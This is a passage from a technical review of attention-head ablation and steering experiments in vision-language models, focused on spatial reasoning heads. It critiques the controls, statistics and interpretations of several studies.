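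*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports a much larger effect from removing 20 heads, chosen because they attend to the correct region of the image while the model writes its answer. Removing them lowered accuracy at locating described objects by up to 80 points across four VLMs, while removing 20 random heads did little. This independently supports the general finding that a few well-chosen heads can have a large effect. But the drop doesn't show whether a model lost the ability to find the object or the ability to write coordinates. Guessing a location almost never succeeds, so either failure would bring accuracy close to zero.

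True-or-false questions can separate these two failures if researchers count unusable responses separately. They could also ignore the written response and compare only the logits of "true" and "false". A model without spatial knowledge would then score about 50%, even if removing the heads had also stopped it from answering in the required format.

### Results on other benchmarks

The CogVision paper tests whether the damage extends beyond its own questions, with 200 questions from each of two existing benchmarks. OK-VQA asks about photographs and requires outside knowledge, and CLEVR-Math asks for simple sums about rendered objects. The researchers removed the heads for high-level visual reception in the first case and the math heads in the second:

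| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | CLEVR-Math before | CLEVR-Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% | 53% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

Only four of the 12 scores fell by more than ten points, and three rose, although the paper describes a significant drop across all models.

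Some models scored so low before ablation that the tests could barely have shown a drop. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns that an ablation is uninformative if the score has no room to move. Both Gemma models started at 14% on CLEVR-Math, so removing their math heads could not lower the score much. InternVL3-2B's rise from 20% to 29% is also hard to interpret, because the unmodified model was already failing most of the questions.

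This doesn't explain the results for OK-VQA. InternVL3-8B scored 51% with all its heads and 53% without those for high-level visual reception, although removing the same heads had lowered its text score on CogVision's recognition steps from 91.25% to 65.97%. Recognising objects in OK-VQA may depend on other heads, or the model may answer many of the questions from their wording. Testing it without the pictures would show how much vision the questions require.

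The lack of any change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less surprising, because removing its recognition heads in CogVision lowered its judged score by a relatively small 11 points.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the only model whose scores collapsed on both benchmarks, and it also had the most severe losses in CogVision. Its score of 0% on CLEVR-Math could mean that it lost its arithmetic or its ability to answer at all. The evidence for specialised math heads is somewhat better in InternVL3-8B, because it still scored 13% and removing these heads hurt its math steps in CogVision significantly more than removing random ones. A random control on the benchmark itself would have helped here too.

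### Zero, average or another question's output

Multiplying a head's output by 0.001 removes more than the information it carries about the current question. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits the output $h$ for an input $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average for input $x$. For example, if a head outputs 5.42 when the dog faces left and 4.58 when it faces right, its average is 5, and only the deviation of ±0.42 depends on the dog's direction. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the 5, even though later layers may have come to depend on a value of about 5 for every question during training.

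Zero ablation can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to a head's function. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts required for a task needed more of them to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because, in preliminary tests, practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model is sensitive to the complete removal of those heads, not as an accurate measure of what they normally contribute.

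The average also depends on which tokens and inputs go into it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calculates a separate average for each position in the text over 20,000 samples. It leaves the marker at the start of the text unchanged because heads may attend to that marker when nothing else is relevant, which makes the marker function as a fixed part of the model. CogVision's formula does not make this exception.

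A third method, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on another input. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared these methods in language models and vision transformers. Resampling usually did the most damage, while the least harmful method varied with the model and the setting.

CogVision compared three kinds of ablation in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but its versions of mean ablation and resampling are unusual, because the replacements came from a different function. The heads for language knowledge recall, for instance, received outputs from high-level visual reception questions, either the average or that of a single random question. The judge's scores were:

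| Functional heads removed | Near zero | Average from another function | One question from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | 6.45% | 3.80% | 0.00% |
| High-level visual reception | 16.67% | 17.39% | 20.45% |
| Visual knowledge recall | 75.76% | 66.67% | 62.12% |
| Language information extraction | 62.96% | 35.19% | 35.79% |
| Language knowledge recall | 57.14% | 10.00% | 12.86% |
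| Math reasoning | 2.43% | 37.17% | 17.07% |
| Inference | 0.00% | 3.80% | 14.32% |
| Decision-making | 3.13% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

All three methods reduced accuracy to about 20% or less for inference, decision-making and both kinds of visual reception, so deleting the heads' usual output can't fully explain those drops.

The language knowledge recall heads behave quite differently. The percentages are consistent with a set of 70 steps, which would mean the model answered 40 correctly when the heads' outputs were set close to zero, 7 when they were replaced with the average output from another function, and 9 when they were replaced with the output from another question. The model can therefore often recall a fact without these heads, but it usually fails when their output is what they would produce for a recognition question.

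One explanation is that the heads signal what kind of question the model is answering, which is the property the probe used to select them. A recall question would then reach later layers marked as a recognition question. Alternatively, the inserted outputs may not fit the rest of the model's activations. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average over other recall questions would help distinguish these explanations, because it would preserve the "recall" signal while removing the particular fact. If accuracy stayed high, the damage probably came from signalling the wrong kind of question.

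Math reasoning shows the opposite pattern. Accuracy was 2.43% when the math heads' output was near zero, but 37.17% when it was replaced with their average output on visual recall questions. That average contains nothing about the sum the model has to calculate, so much of the collapse at near zero must come from losing the heads' ordinary background output. The 2.43% result therefore exaggerates how much of the calculation takes place in these heads.

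The heads for language information extraction seem important under one ablation method but not another. Accuracy was 62.96% when the researchers scaled these heads to near zero and 59.26% when they scaled down random heads instead, so the model seems able to do without the specialised heads. When the researchers replaced the specialised heads' outputs with outputs from another function, accuracy fell to about 35%. But they didn't try this replacement on random heads, so any 58 heads might have caused a similar drop.

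## Selectivity, sufficiency and backup routes

If removing some heads lowers accuracy on tests of a function, the model was using those heads under the test conditions. Separate experiments are needed to show that the heads serve only that function, that they are sufficient for it, and that nothing else in the model can replace them.

### Does a head serve only one function?

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient loses an ability after brain damage, because the damaged area may matter for many abilities. The standard they use is a double dissociation. Damage to one area impairs ability A and spares ability B, while damage to another area impairs B and spares A. For attention heads, it could look like this (the numbers are invented, for a model that scores 90% on both kinds of question when intact):

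| Heads removed | Left-right questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial heads | 55% | 88% |
| Counting heads | 87% | 40% |

The second row shows that counting performance drops sharply when a different set of heads is removed. This rules out the possibility that counting questions are robust to almost any ablation, perhaps because they are easier. The first row alone would be weak evidence because it leaves that possibility open.

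*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly, although it removes directions in the activations instead of whole heads. It compares a model's ability to match roles to entities, called binding, with its ability to recall the concepts themselves. It counts a comparison only if the model scored within 0.02 on the two tasks beforehand, and it removes the same number of random directions as a control. In Gemma-3-27B, removing ten directions lowered binding accuracy from 0.99 to 0.74, while accuracy on the concepts stayed at 0.92. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.6-27B showed no damage specific to binding. The Gemma-3-27B result fills only one row of the table above, because no second set of directions impaired recall and spared binding.

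*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, the CogVision paper, tests selectivity by removing the heads for one function, such as language knowledge recall, and measuring accuracy on another, such as visual knowledge recall. It reports that removing a function's own heads lowered accuracy on that function significantly more than removing unrelated heads did.

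The unrelated heads also came from a probe, so this comparison makes it unlikely that just any set of high-scoring heads would do the same damage. But it only compares how removing different sets of heads affects the same function, and a double dissociation also requires that removing one function's heads leave the other function largely intact. If removing a function's own heads lowered its score by 60 points and removing unrelated heads lowered it by 30, the paper's conclusion would hold, but both sets would also be doing something more general. CogVision also has no separate label for spatial perception, so this test can't show that spatial heads are selective.

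The paper also supports selectivity with an example. After losing its math heads, a model miscounted purple cylinders, but the paper describes its visual abilities as "largely unaffected". However, the intact model had described the cylinders as small, medium and large, and the damaged one described two small and one large, so its perception of size, or at least its description of it, had also changed.

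The attention patterns suggest a coarser division between functions. Among the 30 top heads for each function, those for visual reception attended mostly to the image and those for language knowledge recall mostly to the text. Some heads attended to both. Attention to the image narrows down a head's possible functions, but it doesn't show whether the head helps recognise an object or locate it.

### Early steps and later steps

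A function can also fail the double-dissociation test for a good reason. If the model has to recognise objects before it can count them, removing the recognition heads should damage counting too. The CogVision paper looked for this kind of hierarchy in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by removing the heads for five early functions and testing three later ones. It used only steps that the intact model had answered correctly, so every score would be 100% without the ablation:

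| Heads removed | Math reasoning | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge recall | 50.00% | 54.55% | 54.17% |
| Language knowledge recall | 16.67% | 56.25% | 65.22% |
| Language information extraction | 22.22% | 57.89% | 51.61% |
| Low-level visual reception | 27.27% | 72.73% | 59.09% |
| High-level visual reception | 33.96% | 64.29% | 53.95% |

Math fell furthest in every row, with the largest drop, 83.33 points, occurring when the language recall heads were removed. The paper, however, emphasises the effect on decision-making.

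This test has no random control. In the paper's main ablation, the same model scored 63.44% on decision-making with random heads removed. The conditions were not identical, but some decision-making scores in the table are above that figure and others are below it, so they provide little evidence that decisions depend on the early functions. Math and inference scores, however, fell below their random controls in every row.

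Some of the percentages may also be based on very few questions. A score of 16.67% could be one correct answer out of six, and 22.22% could be two out of nine.

The model's own answers became part of the prompt for later steps. One CogVision problem asks for an odds ratio, a measure of how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. The model reads four numbers from a table, recalls the formula, and calculates 400 × 400 / (100 × 100) = 16. If it recalls the wrong formula after losing its recall heads, the calculation will go wrong even if every component used for arithmetic is intact. The later step depends on the earlier one through the written text, and the math heads may not depend on any signal from the recall heads.

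Repeating the test with correct earlier answers in the prompt would distinguish these possibilities. If math accuracy recovered, wrong earlier answers must have caused the drop. Showing a hierarchy would also require finding that removing the math heads leaves recall and recognition mostly intact.

### How much a narrow test can miss

Even a perfect double dissociation tests only the two functions in the table, and a head may have others. Anthropic used HeadVis, its tool for examining heads on a broad range of text, to show that heads earlier work had linked to line widths and multiple-choice answers also have other functions. Another HeadVis case study shows how convincing a narrow test can be.

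Luger and colleagues noticed a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seemed to attend to the item that doesn't belong. In a list of countries, for example, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia". They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

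The pattern resulted from the head's matrices. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01). In ordinary text, however, many of the examples that activated the head most did not clearly fit this description, and some were not about places. The researchers concluded that they had found part of what the head does with places.

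A result of 98% would be very strong in any study of spatial heads, but it did not rule out the head doing other things, because the sentences were written to test one idea.

Luger and colleagues also point out that one head can do several unrelated jobs without mixing them up because its output has many dimensions. It can encode line widths in one direction and years in another, and later components can read each separately. Ablating the whole head removes both, so for a head with several jobs, removing only the direction that separates left from right would be a more selective experiment.

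### Necessary but far from sufficient

Stöhr and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency, using the heads they had ranked by patching. Their measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's normal behaviour that survives when only a set of heads $H$ is working:

$$\text{faithfulness}(H) = \frac{\bar{F}_H - \bar{F}_\varnothing}{\bar{F}_M - \bar{F}_\varnothing}$$

$\bar{F}$ is the average logit difference between the two possible answers. The subscript $M$ stands for the intact model, and $\varnothing$ for the model with every decoder head ablated. The study used mean ablation, with separate averages for image and text tokens.

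The necessity test ablates only the heads in the set, and the sufficiency test ablates all the others. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every head ablated, so faithfulness is the fraction of the original difference that remains. Ablating the top seven heads reduces the difference to 0.3, a faithfulness of 0.075, so those heads are necessary for over 90% of the effect. Keeping only those seven gives a difference of 0.1, a faithfulness of 0.025, so they are far from sufficient.

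They added heads to the set in order of their patching scores and recorded how many it took to push faithfulness below 0.1 and keep it there:

| Model | Median over 12 test sets | Share of decoder heads | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | 0.4% | 1 to 31 |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 | 0.8% | 6 to 9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | 1.0% | 6 to 27 |

The high end for Gemma comes from front-behind questions, which it answers at chance. This puts the formula's denominator close to zero, so small fluctuations change the result a lot. On the other questions, Gemma needed at most five heads. All three medians are far lower than with randomly ranked heads, so the ranking matters.

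In the sufficiency test, by contrast, faithfulness stayed at zero for most set sizes and exceeded 0.5 only when 71 to 100% of the decoder's heads were working. In Ministral, 71% would be about 590 heads. The test covered large sets only at wide intervals, such as 128, 192 and 256 heads, so the true threshold may be somewhat lower, though it would still be a large part of the decoder.

These results don't contradict each other, because a group of heads can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, as described earlier, relay heads carry a pointer from the question to the place where the model writes its answer, and blocking them ruins the answer. But if they were the only heads working, no binding heads would have matched the object to a place, so the relay heads would have no pointer to carry.

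Gemma's most influential head, head 0 in layer 17, depends heavily on the rest of the network. When researchers patched it from one picture's run into another's, it transferred the entire left-right difference, but all the other heads were processing the question and picture as usual. When the other heads are replaced with their averages, the same head has almost no effect.

The sufficiency test may therefore measure what the decoder needs to answer any question more than how it handles spatial relations. The random rankings support this, because faithfulness exceeded 0.5 when 70 to 100% of heads, chosen at random, were working, almost the same range as with the careful rankings. A more specific test would replace the other heads' outputs with their outputs for the picture with the objects swapped. Those heads could then still identify the mug and process the question, but any information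 they contributed about the arrangement would support the wrong answer.

Gemma's necessity result is more complicated on some test sets, including left-right questions about rendered objects. Removing the top one or two heads made faithfulness negative, meaning that the model had begun to favour the opposite answer. Stöhr and colleagues attribute this to other heads that normally counteract the top head and dominate when it is removed. Removing more heads, up to four in total, brought faithfulness back to about zero.

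Removing the first head therefore doesn't erase the spatial information, even though the head passes the threshold of 0.1. A model that consistently says "right" when the answer is "left" can still tell the two pictures apart. In these cases the model needs the head to answer correctly, but other heads still encode the difference between the pictures.

The experiment also does not establish selectivity, because the ablations used only questions about direction. The same heads might be just as necessary for questions about colour.

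### Reasoning around missing heads

Whether other parts of the model can do the same job may depend on how the model is allowed to answer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Matching Object or Relation?* with a task from developmental psychology. A VLM sees two example pictures that share a made-up name, such as "XXX". Each might show three objects in the order small, large, small. The model then has to choose which of two new pictures is also an XXX. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses objects from the examples but breaks the pattern.

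Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the researchers measured how often a model chose the picture with the same pattern. They presented 729 trials in both orders, so a model that always answers "Image A" scores exactly 50%. Young children tend to match the objects, while adults tend to match the relation. The models varied in a similar way with size:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
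|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |

Minegishi and colleagues compared the activations for the four pictures in each layer. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, activations were similar for pictures with the same objects in early layers and for pictures with the same pattern in later ones. The shift occurred about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose choices were at chance level, similarity depended mainly on the objects throughout the model.

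They then patched each head of Gemma-4-26B between two versions of a trial, one with the matching pattern as Image A and the other with it as Image B. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. Head 12 in layer 28 favoured the relational choice most strongly, and head 11 in layer 12 favoured the object choice. The strongest relational head was in the second half of the network in all five other models from the Gemma-4, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families given the same test.

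The key experiment removed the relational heads from Gemma-4-26B by setting their outputs to zero. It used 30 of the most demanding trials in both orders, giving 60 choices per condition:

| Relational heads removed | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |

Ablating three heads was enough to reduce direct answers to chance, but when the prompt added "Let's think step by step", the ablated model made the relational choice every time. For this task, the model therefore needs these heads only when it answers directly. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning takes a separate route through language, but they don't identify how that route works.

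The result leaves some doubt about what the three heads do. The two versions of each trial differ in which letter is correct, so a head that only passes "A" or "B" to the output would also rank as relational. The strongest head is in one of the last of the model's 30 layers, where it could plausibly have that role.

The score of exactly 50% supports the same conclusion. The researchers propose that an object circuit competes with the relational one. If the object circuit had determined the answer once the relational heads were removed, the model should have chosen the reused objects and scored well below 50%, as Gemma-4-E2B did. Instead, it behaved as if it could no longer distinguish the options or always gave the same letter. When the model reasons in writing first, it could take the letter from its own text, which might not require these heads. The table also lacks a control in which three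 random heads are removed.

A second experiment gives some evidence that the heads do more than pass on a letter. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Minegishi and colleagues removed the three strongest relational heads from Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B and tested the models on 66 and 80 puzzles respectively. Because the intact 26B model solved only about 23% of the puzzles completely, they scored each answer by its share of correct cells and gave zero to grids of the wrong shape. In both models, removing the relational heads lowered this score more than removing three random heads.

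The random heads came from all over the network instead of from the same layers, which makes them a weak control. The researchers also list a condition without the three strongest *object* heads, which would be a better test of selectivity, but they published only the comparison with random heads.

These findings affect how to interpret ablations of spatial heads, because the usual prompts leave little room for written reasoning. CogVision instructs the model not to include any explanation, and Stöhr and colleagues asked for a single word, so both sets of results show which heads matter for short answers.

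Reasoning may help less with left and right, though. In the pattern task, a model can describe each picture in words and compare the descriptions. But to write "the mug is on the left", it must already have found the mug's position in the picture. Written reasoning could replace heads that combine two known positions, but probably not heads that find those positions. Repeating the ablations of Stöhr and colleagues with and without step-by-step reasoning would test this.

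### Self-repair

A model can also compensate within a single run, without writing anything down, which is called self-repair. Researchers first studied it in models that read only text. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence about two people. When they removed the heads that copied the name, other heads that had contributed little began to copy it instead. They called these backup heads. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers, which they called the "Hydra effect".

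Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair is common but incomplete, and that it varies a lot between inputs. Some of it happens because the model rescales the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. If removing a head's output shortens that vector, the rescaling enlarges what is left.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this effect from genuine backup in six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It measures each head's contribution to the answer with the final rescaling factor fixed at its value from the intact run. It defines backup heads as the smallest set of remaining heads that accounts for 90% of the positive response to the ablation, excluding heads that normally suppress the correct name.

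A model may also have other heads that already do the same work as the ablated ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Removing the five most obvious ones reduced the gain from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model.

The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B can usually name the right letter without its gaze heads. This seems to reflect a second route that is normally active rather than self-repair, because the model retrieves the letter at other tokens before the gaze heads act.

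None of the ablation studies of spatial heads described so far measured whether the remaining heads changed their outputs in response. Stöhr and colleagues eliminated 90% of the effect by removing 1% of the heads, so the other heads in their models could not fully compensate. But a search that tests heads one at a time could still miss some heads because of partial self-repair.

To test whether later heads compensate for the loss of a spatial head, researchers could remove that head and record how each later head's contribution to the answer changes. They could then repeat the ablation while holding the later heads at their original outputs. If accuracy falls further than in the first ablation, the later heads had been compensating.

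### When removing heads helps

Removing heads sometimes improves a model's answers. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) allows for this by learning a gate for each head, a number that controls how much of the head's output gets through. It then classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to their effect on a task. The heads in Gemma that counteract its most influential spatial head would be candidates for the interfering group.

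A head's role may also change with model size. In *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, Tran (2026) studied how Pythia language models learn terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". The paper's "binding heads" connect the tokens of such a term rather than matching objects to places. Removing them lowered performance by 16.7% in a model with 160 million parameters and raised it by 33.3% in one with 2.8 billion. Tran concludes that the heads are necessary in the small model and interfere in the large one.

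The study found this reversal using only 12 prompts, which cover three terms. A score of 16.7% is therefore two answers and 33.3% is four, so the result could easily change with other terms. The study also doesn't show whether the larger model has better heads for the same function or no longer needs that function.

Models of similar size can also differ in their circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied one procedure to three language models with about a billion parameters each. It selected heads by their attention patterns on four tasks, ablated them and compared the damage with that from ablating matched random heads. The procedure transferred between models, but the circuits it identified in one model did not carry over to the others.

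## What happens when the heads are amplified

A model might answer spatial questions wrongly because its spatial heads are too weak to outweigh everything else that affects the answer. If so, strengthening them should correct some of the errors. The CogVision and CogVSR studies tried this with a rule from earlier work on making language models more truthful. The rule acts directly on the heads, whereas Spatial Head Activation changes only the picture.

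### Adding a fixed vector

The researchers first sort a head's outputs by whether the model answered correctly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

$$\text{dir} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}[x]$$

They then measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along this direction, and add the same vector to the head's output on every new question:

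$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\text{dir}$$

Both studies set the strength $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the direction has length one, which the published formula does not specify, this would move a typical output only from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the head's normal range.

The direction separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so it does not represent "left" or any other spatial content. Steering along it can therefore make a model's bias worse, as with the head that outputs +0.42 for a left-facing dog and −0.42 for a right-facing one. Suppose a model is shown 100 dogs of each kind and answers "left" too often, getting 90 of the left-facing dogs right but only 60 of the right-facing ones. If the head's output always matches the picture, it averages +0.084 on correct answers and −0.252 on incorrect ones. The direction is then positive, and steering pushes the model further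 towards "left".

If the head's output instead matches the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, the average on incorrect answers is +0.252. The direction is then negative, and steering reduces the bias. In both cases steering adds the same amount for every picture, so the rule can shift a general preference for one answer but can't make this head better at telling left from right. Real heads have many dimensions, and the direction might also contain something that helps on every question, such as a stronger signal to use the image.

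### Gains of a few answers

Ma and colleagues steered three models on CogVSR's subquestions and on 200 questions from each of its four source benchmarks. For the benchmarks, they steered the spatial perception and relational reasoning heads together. A language model judged the answers:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial perception steps | 80.04% → 81.89% | 74.95% → 75.62% | 72.84% → 74.55% |
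| Relational reasoning steps | 82.11% → 83.76% | 76.68% → 77.40% | 74.33% → 74.90% |
| VSR | 62.47% → 63.72% | 65.82% → 66.91% | 64.35% → 65.28% |
| Spatial457 | 38.71% → 39.15% | 32.18% → 32.40% | 41.23% → 41.85% |
| SpatialEval | 45.33% → 45.81% | 39.61% → 39.90% | 47.92% → 48.45% |
| 3DSRBench | 34.16% → 34.95% | 28.87% → 29.40% | 36.58% → 37.20% |

The largest benchmark gain, 1.25 points for Qwen on VSR, amounts to two or three answers out of 200. Even if steering had corrected three answers and introduced no errors, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four. All 12 benchmark scores rose, which is better evidence than any single gain. If the results were independent, that would happen by chance about one time in 4,000.

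However, a single pass over 200 questions can only give scores that are multiples of 0.5 points, and the steered scores, like the ablation scores on these benchmarks, are not. Averaging several passes could explain the decimals, but a score of 62.47% would take at least 15 passes. Readers can't test whether the gains are larger than the noise without knowing how the scores were produced.

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* reports steering results that are easier to interpret, because its benchmark scores are all multiples of 0.5. Its main example is InternVL3-8B, whose accuracy on visual knowledge recall rose from 88.54% to 91.67%, a gain of three correct answers on the 96 test steps for that function. Across six models and eight functions, accuracy rose in about two-thirds of the comparisons, fell in about one in eight, and did not change in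 the rest.

On three outside benchmarks, 13 of the 18 scores rose, four stayed the same and one fell. The largest gains were 3 points, or six more correct answers. One of these was on VisuLogic, a set of visual puzzles on which the unmodified models scored 24 to 27%, about the same as guessing among four options.

Both studies' tables compare the steered model only with the unmodified one. Applying the same steering to random heads would show whether the gains depend on the chosen heads.

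The published examples show that steering can change what a model reports about an image. Asked for the maximum of a plotted function, one model originally gave 16, the height of a vertex it had placed at (2, 16). With its math heads steered, it read the correct value, 1, from the graph. In another case, steering made a correct answer wrong. The picture showed a bathroom under repair with a toilet that had no tank, and the question was whom to call. The unmodified model answered "plumber". With its heads for high-level visual reception steered, it no longer mentioned the toilet and answered "handyman". The CogVision paper suggests that steering gave more weight to the tools and materials in the picture.

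### The same rule with other heads

Stöhr and colleagues applied this rule, which they call shift steering, to heads they had found by patching. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the average F1 score on direction questions fell by 0.4 points in Gemma3-4B and by 0.2 points in both InternVL3.5-4B and Ministral3-3B.

The rule also can't be applied when a model makes no errors on the training examples, because there are no incorrect answers to average and the direction is undefined. This happened in three of the eight groups of questions for Ministral and six for InternVL, so InternVL's average covers only two groups.

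The models, heads and questions all differ from those behind the CogVSR result, so this is not an exact replication. Stöhr and colleagues steered only one head in Gemma, seven in Ministral and 12 in InternVL, while CogVision's sets contain 10% of a model's heads. They also measured which of two answers the model preferred, instead of asking a judge to rate a written answer. A tenth of a standard deviation applied to a single head could easily have no effect even if the rule works on larger sets.

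Stronger shifts did not help much either. The researchers tried strengths of up to 8, and for most combinations of model and dataset, every strength lowered accuracy on the training examples. They then chose a separate strength for each of the three most promising cases and compared the results with those of their own method on the same What'sUp photographs:

| Model and question | Shift steering, tuned separately | Projective steering, one strength for all |
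|---|---|---|
| Gemma, left-right | +2.0 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma, above-below | +3.1 points | +8.3 points |
| Ministral, front-behind | +2.5 points | +20.2 points |

### Amplifying the difference between left and right

Projective steering starts from a direction that does have spatial content. For left-right questions, $v$ is the head's average output when the answer is "left" minus its average when the answer is "right", scaled to length one. If $\mu$ is the head's average over all training examples, the rule is

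$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\langle h-\mu,\, v\rangle v$$

The term in angle brackets is how far the head's output $h$ deviates from its average along $v$. The rule enlarges that deviation and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Stöhr and colleagues chose a strength of 2.75, which makes the deviation 3.75 times as large.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, with $\mu = (5, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$:

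| Signal from the head | $h$ | $h-\mu$ | Deviation along $v$ | Vector added | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (5, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | (0.66, 0.88) | (5.66, 2.38) |
| Right | (5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | −0.4 | (−0.66, −0.88) | (4.34, −0.38) |
| Neither | (5.4, 0.7) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (5.4, 0.7) |

Shift steering would add the same vector in all three rows. Projective steering pushes the first two outputs in opposite directions, increasing the deviation along $v$ from ±0.4 to ±1.5. The third output differs from the average in a way unrelated to left and right, so projective steering doesn't change it.

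Amplifying a head can fix errors when its signal is correct but too weak. Suppose the correct answer is "left" for one picture and "right" for another, and the rest of the model contributes a constant 1 in favour of "left". If the head contributes +0.4 for the first picture and −0.4 for the second, the totals are 1.4 and 0.6, so the model answers "left" for both. Amplifying the head's contributions to ±1.5 changes the totals to 2.5 and −0.5, and both answers are correct. But if the head favours "right" for a picture where the answer is "left", amplifying it strengthens the error.

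Stöhr and colleagues calculated $\mu$ and $v$ on half of the picture pairs and tested the method on the other half. These are the changes in F1, in percentage points:

| Pictures | Relation | Gemma | InternVL | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | left-right | +9.8 | 0.0 | +20.4 |
| | above-below | +19.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3D objects | left-right | +5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | above-below | +5.8 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
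| | front-behind | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs | left-right | +5.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| | above-below | +12.1 | +12.6 | +8.6 |
| | front-behind | 0.0 | +4.1 | +24.0 |
| Average | | +7.2 | +2.0 | +6.3 |

Accuracy stayed the same or fell in half of the 24 results, mostly because the model had no errors to correct. InternVL already answered every question correctly in six of the eight groups, so its average gain comes entirely from the other two. Ministral also started at 100% on the 3D objects, and steering lowered its above-below accuracy on them to 97.7%.

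The researchers explain Gemma's front-behind results differently. Gemma was answering at chance, and they suggest that its heads had no clear signal to amplify.

The gains appear to come from better use of the pictures. Every question in these datasets is asked about two pictures, with opposite correct answers, so a model that ignores the pictures scores exactly 50%, whichever answer it favours. Steering raised Ministral's front-behind accuracy from 67.4% to 87.6%, so its answers must have come to depend more on the pictures.

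Liao and colleagues improved above-below answers almost as much with a grey rectangle as with the real picture, but their test lacked this protection. The correct answer was "below" in 69% of cases, and the unmodified model got only about 40% of those right, compared with 99% of the "above" cases. Any change that made the model answer "below" more often was therefore likely to raise its score, with or without a picture. On their left-right questions, however, the gain was 3 points with the picture and about zero without it.

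### Does it matter which heads are steered?

As a control, Stöhr and colleagues steered the same number of random heads with the same rule and strength. Average accuracy changed by +0.1 points in Gemma, −0.1 in InternVL and −0.4 in Ministral, compared with gains of 7.9, 1.4 and 6.5 for the selected heads. This rules out the possibility that amplifying any few heads would help, but it doesn't show how much the layers matter, because the random heads came from the whole decoder.

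The selected heads were those from the necessity test, which used a 90% threshold. For Gemma, steering a larger set, whose removal eliminates 99% rather than 90%, raised accuracy by 13.3 points instead of 7.9, but lowered its score on VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, by 2.5 points. Larger sets brought no further improvement in the other two models. Steering only the top head raised Ministral's accuracy by 4.2 points and InternVL's by 0.1.

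The comparison with shift steering is harder to interpret because projective steering differs in several ways. It uses a direction based on spatial labels, adapts the change to each input and makes that change much larger. Stöhr and colleagues emphasise the adaptation to the input. Researchers could isolate that factor by amplifying each head's deviation along the correct-minus-incorrect direction and measuring how much of the gain remains.

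### The cost on other questions

The abstract describes the method as not degrading general question answering, but the results show a small cost. The researchers tested the steered models on yes-or-no questions from three datasets, after removing any about spatial relations. The average changes in F1 were:

| Model | POPE | GQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| InternVL | −0.4 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
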